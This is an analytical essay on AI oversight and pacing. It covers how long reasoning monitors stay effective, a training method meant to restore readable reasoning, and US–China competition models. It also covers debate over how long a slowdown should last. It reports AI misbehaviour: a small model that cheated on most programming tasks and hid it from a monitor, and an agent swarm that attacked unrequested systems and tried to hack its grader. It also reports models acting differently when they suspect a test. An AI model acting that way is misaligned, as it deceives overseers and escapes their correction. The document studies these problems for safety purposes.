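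The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months because the first search hadn't included the right transcripts, not because the model had hidden it. So some oversight failures don't depend on how capable the model is.

Limited testing time is another problem. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviors appeared only afterward, in monitored internal use, because long-running tasks are difficult to test in a day. The institute takes this as a reason to rely more on staged release and continued monitoring. That makes sense, but it means overseers are still learning about a model's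 dangers while people are using it.

AI monitors also improve, and a stronger monitor may keep up with a stronger model for some time. Monitoring could therefore remain effective for longer than tests with a fixed monitor suggest. But relying on stronger monitors also makes oversight depend on AI systems that may themselves be untrustworthy, which is an especially serious problem when those systems do safety research.

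### What could lengthen the window

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Developers can avoid some of the damage to monitorability with only a modest sacrifice. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra training can restore informative reasoning after other training has degraded it.

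Their method rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable. For each question x, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain z with output o is

$$\log p(o \mid x, z) - \log \bar p(o \mid x)$$

divided by the length of the output. Here p is the probability of that output after that chain, and p̄ is its average probability over all the chains for the same question. Reasoning that could have led to any output earns nothing. A second term discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain, so that it can't easily raise its score by giving its words private meanings.

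In one experiment, researchers first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, which saves computing power. An AI judge rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. Extra training then restored some of the lost completeness and readability, but the model used more computing power again, which reduced the savings.

| Test | Original score | After shortening | Loss recovered | Savings given up |
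|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 18% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 28% |

The first two results are good trade-offs. The mathematics result is not clearly one, since giving up 28% of the savings recovered only 24% of the loss, and shortening the reasoning less from the start might have worked as well. Competition problems also seem closer than general knowledge questions to the long, difficult reasoning that monitors most need to follow.

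A second experiment used a small model that cheated on 86% of programming tasks and hid it so well that a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the extra training, the model cheated on about 27% of tasks, and the monitor caught 37% of that cheating while wrongly flagging 4% of honest solutions. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of tasks to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less.

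Both models are much weaker than the current frontier. The method also repairs damage from particular kinds of training, but it does not stop models from getting better at reasoning without writing, an ability that OpenAI's results link to general progress in pretraining. Developers could also decline to use latent reasoning, giving up whatever performance it would have added. That sacrifice could become very large if a rival accepted the loss of readable text and pulled ahead.

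Other methods might take over as written reasoning becomes less informative. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe action monitoring as a baseline that is useful where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but insufficient on its own. The experts disagreed about whether combining it with control measures, such as blocking or undoing suspicious actions, would be enough to prevent harm. Companies have begun to use simple tools that read a model's internal activity, but the more advanced ones aren't ready for broad safety-critical use. Training models to be more open about their own behavior is at an early stage, but many of the experts thought it could become central to oversight with enough effort.

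Preserving readable reasoning would therefore gain time for its replacements too, though perhaps not much in a fast takeoff.

### From measurements to months

No published measurement yet gives the lifetime of a monitoring or control measure in months. AISI compares recent models with earlier ones, which shows the direction of change but not when a safeguard will fail. An estimate would need results from the same test on many models, with the date of each. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have made this easier by releasing most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets and the code for computing a common score. OpenAI also said it would track controllability in its new models, starting with GPT-5.4.

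Predicting how long monitoring will hold requires knowing the point at which it fails, as well as the trend in how much models can do without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning, but no one knows how much thinking a seriously harmful plan requires. If it requires an hour, monitoring of written reasoning may be close to its limit, but if it requires several days, much more time remains. Researchers would have to establish this separately for different kinds of harm, and check what share of known misbehavior a monitor catches as the required reasoning gets shorter.

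Estimates for tests would also need figures on how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Developers could run the same scenario at different levels of realism and report how often the model misbehaves and how often it suspects a test in each version. If the misbehavior rate stayed the same as suspicion rose, a figure like 96% would be much less alarming.

The missing data on overseers would be fairly easy to collect. A company could put known mistakes into AI-written work of increasing difficulty and record what share its reviewers find, with and without AI assistance. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how quickly the work was becoming too difficult for reviewers to check.

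## How long before a rival closes the window?

A monitor that would work for another three years adds little research time if a rival without one builds a dangerous system in six months. A developer's or country's lead, the number of months it is ahead of its closest rival, limits how long its restraint alone can help. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops capability research while its rival carries on as usual. The most advanced AI in the world gets no more dangerous for six months. Then the rival pulls ahead, and the pause no longer delays anything. The company can stay paused and keep doing safety research, but that research then helps only if the rival uses it.

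A single company's closest rival is usually in the same country. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a commentary by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, compares scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score 65, 62 and 62, and the best Chinese model scores 47. A US company that holds back alone would therefore probably be overtaken by another US company long before China caught up.

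### Three companies in a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) works out how competition affects the pace of AI development. Three companies go through the same takeoff scenario as in Gan's other papers, and each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

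A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard by enough. Gan calls the required amount the hurdle. For N racing companies it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where r is the monthly rate at which companies discount later profits (0.25%), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). The discount rate is multiplied by N because a company that slows down makes only its own third of the industry safer but gives up the full benefit of being early. The second term is the loss in its odds of winning. With three companies the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

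If a common rule slows all three companies, nobody's odds change and the whole industry becomes safer, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25%. A one-month delay that lowered cumulative hazard by 0.01 would be well worth it for the industry, but no company in the race would choose it on its own.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
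| One company drops to 0.06%, two race | 35% at the other two | About 20 months for those two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint reduces risk only 27% as much as the same restraint would as a common rule, because its rivals slow down only a little.

The common rule without a limit on delay is close to a ban on capability research. The takeoff period still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold by then. Companies that have nearly stopped improving their product seem unlikely to expand their computing power that fast, so a real takeoff under such a rule could take much longer.

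Requiring more safety research helps less than slowing everyone down. In the model, if every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With a common limit on speed as well, it falls to 4.1%. Without that limit, companies partly cancel the benefit of the safety requirement by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves nothing for customers. Gan's calculation leaves out companies' need for revenue, so the true offset is probably smaller. The model also predicts no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because the accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

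Gan chose κ to make companies spend 50% on capability research, so the model isn't evidence that they race this hard. If the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early, they would spend 8%, take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. The advantage of a common rule over one company's restraint seems less sensitive to this choice than these percentages are, because it comes from the structure of the hurdle.

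Gan assumes the companies have no foreign competitors. If a rival outside the common rule were about a year behind, the companies would have to stop at roughly the 12-month version, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe instead of 6%. The risk therefore depends heavily on the size of the US lead over China.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in October. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire estimated six to eight months in July. He cited a joint US-UK government assessment that Kimi K3, a model from China's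 Moonshot AI, was about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and, with enough chips, run it. Open-weight models shorten the window differently from national rivals because they make a capability available to everyone, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index.

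*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so any single figure depends on the date. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that companies have not released.

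The measured gap between US and Chinese AI varies widely by test. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis added harder software engineering and research tasks to its index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world on the old version and now ranks twelfth. 祁 thinks the new index may reveal a gap that older benchmarks missed. It tests long, independent work, which is what makes AI useful for AI research, so it is probably the better guide to who would lead in a takeoff.

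### Why a halt could last longer than the lead

Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at four to eight months but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese progress relies partly on US progress. One channel is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another company's model's answers to many thousands of queries. If US models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have no better models to distill and no better algorithms or model weights to steal.

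In *["How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question]*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that come from the US. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a fraction h of China's usual pace is homegrown and the rest rises and falls with the US pace. If the US slows to a fraction p of its usual pace, China's pace becomes h + (1 − h)p, and the lead shrinks by h(1 − p) months every month. By the time a lead of L months is gone, the US has delayed its own progress by

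$$D = \frac{L}{h}$$

months. The pace p drops out. The US can stop completely and use up the delay quickly, or run at half speed and take twice as long, but the total is the same. With a six-month lead, a total of 12 months means that about half of China's progress is homegrown. If it were three quarters, the US would get only eight months, and if it were a quarter, 24. Smuggled chips would keep arriving during a US pause, so they count as homegrown here even though they come from abroad.

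By Gan's formula, a six-month pause at the start of the takeoff period leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe, while a 12-month pause leaves a 40% chance.

Nobody knows how much of China's progress is homegrown. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the share is small, because the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, about as long as it might take to distill a US model and release the result. This is weak evidence, because a steady gap in computing power between the two countries, which an older AI Futures Project post expected, could also keep the lag steady. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models are a very good way to start a model off on reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. McGuire's view is somewhere in between. He thinks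 distillation lets a company skip part of an expensive training process, but not all of it.

The essay *America First* suggests measuring how much of each non-US release derives from the public capabilities of US models. That would help, but even a good measurement could overstate how long China would take to close the window. Chinese companies could still distill existing US models after a halt, so they might slow down only after learning all they could from them.

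### Nine times the computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack, who works with the research organization Forethought, argues that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect, because the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Since research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, the US company does research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability.

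The US company therefore has room to slow down. If both companies now spend 66% of their computing power on capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the US company could cut its share to about 19% and still do research as fast as its rival. At the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose, its research would be about 11% slower than its rival's. Both figures ignore copying and assume that the Chinese company divides its chips as the US company does now, which is a guess.

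Parrack's 1.9 also gives a rough check on the homegrown share. If Chinese companies do research about half as fast as US companies but stay a steady few months behind, something else must supply the other half of their progress. That agrees with the one-year estimate. Copying may not be the whole explanation, though, because followers have easier problems to solve and, as Epoch AI points out, companies with few chips can compete by using them more efficiently.

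Computing power also determines how many copies of an AI system a country can run. If China used half of its computing power for research and the US used the same amount, the US would have 17 times as much left as China (8.5 units to 0.5). Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run far more AI workers, including many more that defend against cyberattacks.

Parrack adds that pacing may slow companies down less than people expect. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. Slowing down would also give US companies time to protect their models. They are not on track to withstand theft by a foreign government, which could quickly erase their lead.

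Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while US companies keep theirs separate. The AI Futures Project took this possibility seriously when it estimated that China was only three to six months behind despite a fivefold US advantage. By its older figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If the US has nine times as much as China, all of China has no more than 10%. Google alone would then be ahead of a fully pooled China, but OpenAI would be level or behind. Pooling would weaken Parrack's argument without defeating it, as long as the pacing rule let at least one US company stay ahead.

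Parrack also asks what would happen if export controls failed while the US was going slowly. New Chinese chip factories would take years to matter, so the US would have time to react. A sudden decision to sell China large numbers of advanced chips would be more dangerous, though the US can avoid making it.

The remaining objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. The government can reduce this risk by tying US research spending to China's, for example by keeping it at twice the Chinese level, as Parrack suggests. If China moves faster than expected, US companies can switch chips from serving customers back to research almost immediately. But this works only if the US notices in time, and it can't test models that a Chinese company keeps secret.

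### What export controls add

US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have slowed China substantially, but affect its AI industry as a whole more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips for one impressive model even during a national shortage. The shortage hurts more when the company wants to run thousands of experiments or serve millions of users. Controls should therefore matter more during the takeoff period, when progress depends on running many AI researchers at once.

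Kimi K3 fits this pattern. The White House said that Moonshot trained the model on banned US chips in Thailand, using data it had obtained illicitly from US companies. The model is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and nearly all the cloud chips that can run it come from US firms. The Council on Foreign Relations interview concludes that China is becoming more reliant on US technology as it tries to keep its place. But enforcement is incomplete. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

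Anthropic estimated in May that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both chip smuggling and distillation. That would be five to 17 months longer than Epoch AI's seven-month average. The estimate is a judgment about what policy could achieve, from a company that would benefit from weaker competition, and neither smuggling nor distillation has been stopped. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

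Stopping copying would lengthen the US lead and make China's pace independent of the US pace. If half of China's progress is homegrown, China would then advance at half its usual speed. The US could slow to half speed indefinitely without losing any of its lead. If it first continued at full speed for a year, a six-month lead would grow to 12 months. This makes security against distillation and theft one of the more valuable preparations for pacing. tilmanr and Schaeffer also single out distillation, because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable.

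Open-weight releases by US companies have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, companies that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the common-rule pace, because nobody could get ahead. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the findings. Openness that slows a race between US companies could therefore shorten the US lead over China.

### Domestic pacing or an international agreement

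*America First* suggests, as speculation, that a US slowdown might be enough to slow everyone if Chinese progress mostly follows US progress. It also notes that companies could slow the release of new capabilities more than their internal progress, which would keep the US lead and give rivals less to copy. This would do more to preserve the lead than to protect people from the companies' own most dangerous systems, which would keep improving in private.

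The disagreement is mostly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes stopping because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland notes that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination, and thinks Amodei believes a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland believes getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Someone who thought one extra year would be enough could settle for a domestic slowdown and still share all of Lifland's other views.

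Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind, and would try to slow China down. But the talks could use up the lead. If a complete halt can last about 12 months before China catches up, nine months of failed negotiations would leave only three for safety work during the takeoff period. Slowing research instead of halting it would leave more time to talk, though it might be a weaker signal.

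A country can adopt domestic rules first and still join an international agreement later. Lifland and colleagues propose this order, with the international version following as early as possible. Much of the system for checking how companies use their chips would be the same for both. IFP recommends that the US use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

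There is little public evidence on how China would respond. Chinese leaders have warned against "new historical injustices" in AI, which suggests that they would resist an agreement that fixed China in second place. Anthropic expects a larger US lead to help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, but trying to lock in that lead could also make Chinese leaders less willing to sign an agreement.

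China may have less reason to race than US debates often assume. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" plan in which China accepts being one to two years behind while it catches up in chip production over about ten years. A country with those goals could accept limits on capability research without giving up much, if it could keep deploying AI. But the plan depends on having a US leader to follow, and a long US pause would give Chinese companies a chance at first place that they don't have now.

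祁 adds a reason for Chinese companies to welcome a US slowdown. US companies are trying to stop their capabilities from spreading, which forces followers to rely more on their own chips, data and training methods. 祁 suspects that recursive self-improvement is also becoming an important reason the US has pulled ahead again. If so, rules that limit the use of AI in AI research would slow the US most in the area where its lead is growing, and an agreement that applied the same rules to both countries would set China back less than the US.

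## What turns extra time into research, and how much would be enough?

A lead over rivals, or an agreement with them, gives a developer extra months but doesn't guarantee that the developer will spend them on safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the question about slowing AI was always "what would you do with the extra time". He thinks it had no good answer in 2023, because that year's models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

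Current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that AI companies need this time. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

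Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access. Democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The last step would be to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

### The argument that a pause backfires

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that extra time helps little without stronger models. People almost never get a complex system right on the first try, so they test it, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have broken this feedback loop by restricting researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought they could already align pretty well.

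Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, which Belrose treated as an earlier pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. In Belrose's view, this work taught them very little about aligning powerful AI, and some of it was misleading. Belrose expected a new pause to bring another "winter" for alignment research, with some good work but many false ideas that nobody could test.

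That comparison has weaknesses. Very few people worked on alignment before 2020, which could explain much of the slow progress, and some of the concepts they developed guided later experiments. More importantly, those researchers had no capable language models, while researchers in a pause today would keep the ones that exist. The value of a pause depends on how soon they would run out of useful experiments. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned than it was. Improvements are much easier to imagine for models that break into other organizations' computers during security tests.

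Amodei and Belrose reach different conclusions, but both think that alignment research needs capable models to study and that a pause made little sense in 2023. Amodei's case depends on models having become worth studying since then. If he is right, a year or two of restraint would probably not exhaust what researchers can learn from current models. A ten-year halt might, and Belrose's objection would then apply again. Lifland and colleagues partly accept this point. They want companies to advance when there is a strong argument that it is safe, because more capable systems can do more for safety research.

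Belrose's reasoning even supports a slower pace during a takeoff. Belrose attributed almost all of the catastrophic risk from misalignment to fast takeoffs, in which the next system is so much stronger that well-tested older ones can't help align it. Belrose argued that takeoff would be slow by default and that a pause could make it faster. If AI systems are now speeding up their own development, slowing progress would give researchers more rounds of testing for each gain in capability, without breaking the feedback loop as a complete halt would.

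Belrose also expected governments to carry out a pause badly. For example, officials might have to approve safety experiments, which would slow the research. Chips would also keep improving, so after a ten-year pause they would be 16 times as good for the price, and AI capability would jump suddenly when the pause ended. At the same assumed rate, chips would be only 1.3 to 1.7 times as good for the price after a pause of one or two years, though companies would also have bought many more of them.

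### Work that more people can't speed up

Safety research takes calendar time, people, computing power and access to capable models, and plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a center of early theoretical work on alignment, explained why calendar time is special.

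Suppose aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 are four 25-year projects that can't be split up, because every step depends on the one before. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long projects and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 people would take just as long. If the AI arrives in 26 years, losing two years means the long projects won't be finished in time, even if all 900 person-years of divisible work get done in exchange.

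Soares made these numbers up to illustrate the point, and nobody knows the real ones. As a rule of thumb, he expects that many people can easily divide the work of observing how existing models behave. Theoretical work is harder to divide because it needs the right concepts first. He thinks that in the worst case, theoretical progress might require a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished theory and can see the problem afresh.

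Soares's readers reasonably objected that the examples of slow, sequential progress come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as the rapid technological progress during wars suggests. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another reader suggested that it may not need to be. A practical craft of alignment could be enough if it always stays slightly ahead of AI capabilities, with each generation of aligned AI helping researchers align the next.

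How long alignment takes depends heavily on whether it requires a new theory of minds or mainly experiments. An extra year might be a small fraction of the time needed to develop a new theory, but it could be plenty for experiments. A cycle of training a model, testing it and working out what went wrong might take six weeks, so a team could run eight or nine cycles in a row in a year, and many teams could work at once. AIs doing the research might also shorten the work that has to be done in sequence, if they can think faster than people.

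Even when work can be divided, adding people helps less than one might hope. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two research teams with the same idea have produced only one idea. More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

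The different tasks can be competing approaches to the same problem. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) recommends spreading alignment research over more teams for this reason, and because the existing teams may not have enough time. If ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If they would all fail for the same reason, trying ten is no better than trying one. If every approach needs at least three years to produce results, a two-year delay isn't enough for any of them.

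### What extra computing power adds

Gan's model has a formula for how much faster a company learns about safety when it gives safety research more of its chips. Gan calls this the learning multiplier:

$$y = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{s_0}}$$

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and s₀ is its usual value of 5%. The first half of the formula is what a company learns without dedicated chips, for instance by studying the models its customers use. The second half depends on chips and has diminishing returns, so quadrupling s only doubles it.

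The last column of the table uses Gan's fitted safety yield of 8.3% a month.

| Share for safety research | Speed of learning | Months to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 16 |
| 5% (usual) | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Giving safety research even 20 times its usual share of chips makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, but a difference of this size matters over a year. Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period and then resumes at its old pace. With the usual safety share, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research also gets the 50% of chips that normally goes to capability research, the chance falls to 15%. If all of the chips serve customers instead, learning runs at half speed and the chance falls only to 57%.

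A pause in which all chips serve customers is one way to carry out the simplest option that Lifland and colleagues suggest, which they see as a stopgap. It is simple because an auditor can easily check that a company is doing no research at all. By Gan's formula, six months in which safety research gets the freed chips produces as much learning as about 26 months in which customers get all the chips. A pause that is easy to enforce may therefore waste most of the extra time.

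Both halves of the formula are assumptions that no experiment supports. If three quarters of learning needed no dedicated chips, using every chip for safety research would make learning only 1.87 times as fast, and giving every chip to customers would slow it by only a quarter. The formula also counts only the share of computing power, so in the model a company with four times as many chips learns no faster at the same share. That seems pessimistic for research that consists largely of experiments.

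The usual share of 5% is closer to actual practice. Gan cites Anthropic's figure for one week of 2026, when safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing power. Its share of the company's total computing power was smaller. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. That amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company added more chips. In 2024, Bengio and other leading AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

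Extra chips achieve little if safety researchers can't use the most capable models. Among the rules that slow AI development, a ban on training stops new models from appearing, while a waiting period keeps a new model out of capability research but lets safety researchers study it. Outside researchers depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, which could help find where bad behavior comes from.

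### More safety research without delay

A company can also do more safety research without slowing down if it uses chips that would otherwise serve customers. Gan's paper on allocating computing power estimates the effect of this when capability research keeps its 50% share, so every milestone arrives on time. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

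If the company raises the safety share once and keeps it there, customers' sacrifice allows a share of 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Concentrating safety research at the beginning works better. In Gan's best version of the policy, safety research starts with more than a third of the company's computing power and returns to 5% by the time capability reaches the halfway point. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less early on because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

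By Gan's formula for pauses, cutting the risk from 75% to 51% would otherwise take a pause of about eight months with the usual safety share. So a company that can't slow down because of its rivals can still make a substantial contribution. But 51% is a terrible risk, and there is a limit to how much customers can give up. In the model, even a sacrifice six times as large leaves the risk at 30% if capability research keeps all its chips. If the policy also slows capability research, the risk falls to 21%.

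Whether customers or capability research should give up the chips depends on how the chips are used after the takeoff period. Taking a percentage point from capability research delays the end of the period by only about three days, and it reduces hazard 25% more than taking a point from customers because safety knowledge has longer to build up. But it also makes customers wait longer for the finished AI and for the chips that capability research will no longer need. With the smaller sacrifice, Gan finds that customers are the better source if they can eventually use more than about 63.5% of the company's chips. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too.

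The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could still be below 64%, but it suggests that capability research could give up some chips without losing much.

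Some safety research also makes AI more capable. In Gan's tests, a regulator that had to set the shares without knowing whether this would happen could end up with a risk 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator. Learning whether it would happen removed the whole gap, but learning whether safety research was productive did not reduce it.

Lifland and colleagues propose that companies spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors then don't have to decide whether each project is really about safety, because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, and outsiders could easily spot a flagrant violation. Foreign rivals could also read the results, so the rule works best if publication does discourage companies from labeling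 capability research as safety research.

### A year, ten years or longer

Amodei says that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't quite claim that it would be enough. In November he went further and wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He thinks the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, alignment is difficult, but careful work can solve it with methods that exist or are within reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and objects that Amodei mostly asserts that it will work.

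Lifland doesn't think people are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI systems speed up the research, and expects it to take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project's recommended scenario has ten extra years. Häggström doesn't want to trade speed for safety at all. He compares the situation to driving in fog, where he says slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop the car.

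Longer estimates appeared in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett considered what would happen if companies had to prove that a system was safe before releasing it. He saw this as difficult because an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. Without an incredible breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work internally, he didn't think companies would provide such proof within six months, and he doubted they could in decades or perhaps even centuries. He therefore argued against demanding proof, since a pause that depended on it might never end.

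These estimates partly answer different questions, so a person could consistently accept all three. Amodei estimates how long it takes to greatly reduce the danger, Lifland how long until people know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and Barnett how long until people can prove that a system is safe.

They also disagree about how productive safety research is, and Gan's formula shows how much this matters. The table gives how long a pause at the start of the takeoff period would need to be to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 10%.

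| Productivity of safety research | Usual 5% share | 55% share |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| Half | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| A quarter | Never | 5.7 years |

With productive research and plenty of chips, Amodei's year or two is enough to bring the risk down to 10%. At a quarter of that productivity, reaching 10% takes almost six years even with the larger share. With the usual share, the risk never falls that low, because running the existing model for so long is too dangerous. For someone who puts the initial risk at 25%, a year at the fitted productivity and the usual share is enough to bring it to 10%.

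The table is optimistic. It assumes that everything researchers learn remains useful for stronger models and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. Most people also wouldn't call a 10% chance of catastrophe "very small". Getting down to 2% would take about 28 months with the larger safety share, even at the fitted productivity. Lifland and colleagues think China would need a year to catch up if the US stopped, which is less than half that time. A goal of 2% would therefore probably require an agreement with China, even under fairly hopeful assumptions.

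### What would count as progress

Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so an agreement to slow down could end when researchers reach a milestone instead of on a fixed date. Gan's risk ceiling implies a milestone of almost six halvings of the final model's hazard, but nobody can yet measure even one halving. The agreement therefore needs milestones that people can observe.

Carlsmith's stage-by-stage version of the problem makes it easier to choose checks for whether the extra time is enough. If developers only need to make the next generation of models safe at each stage, they need evidence about that generation, not every later one. They could train a hidden goal into a model and measure how long auditors take to find it. They could also see whether alignment methods still work on a new model without changes, and whether serious misbehavior becomes rarer in realistic tests as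 models get more capable. Failure on any of these checks would suggest that a year or two is too short.

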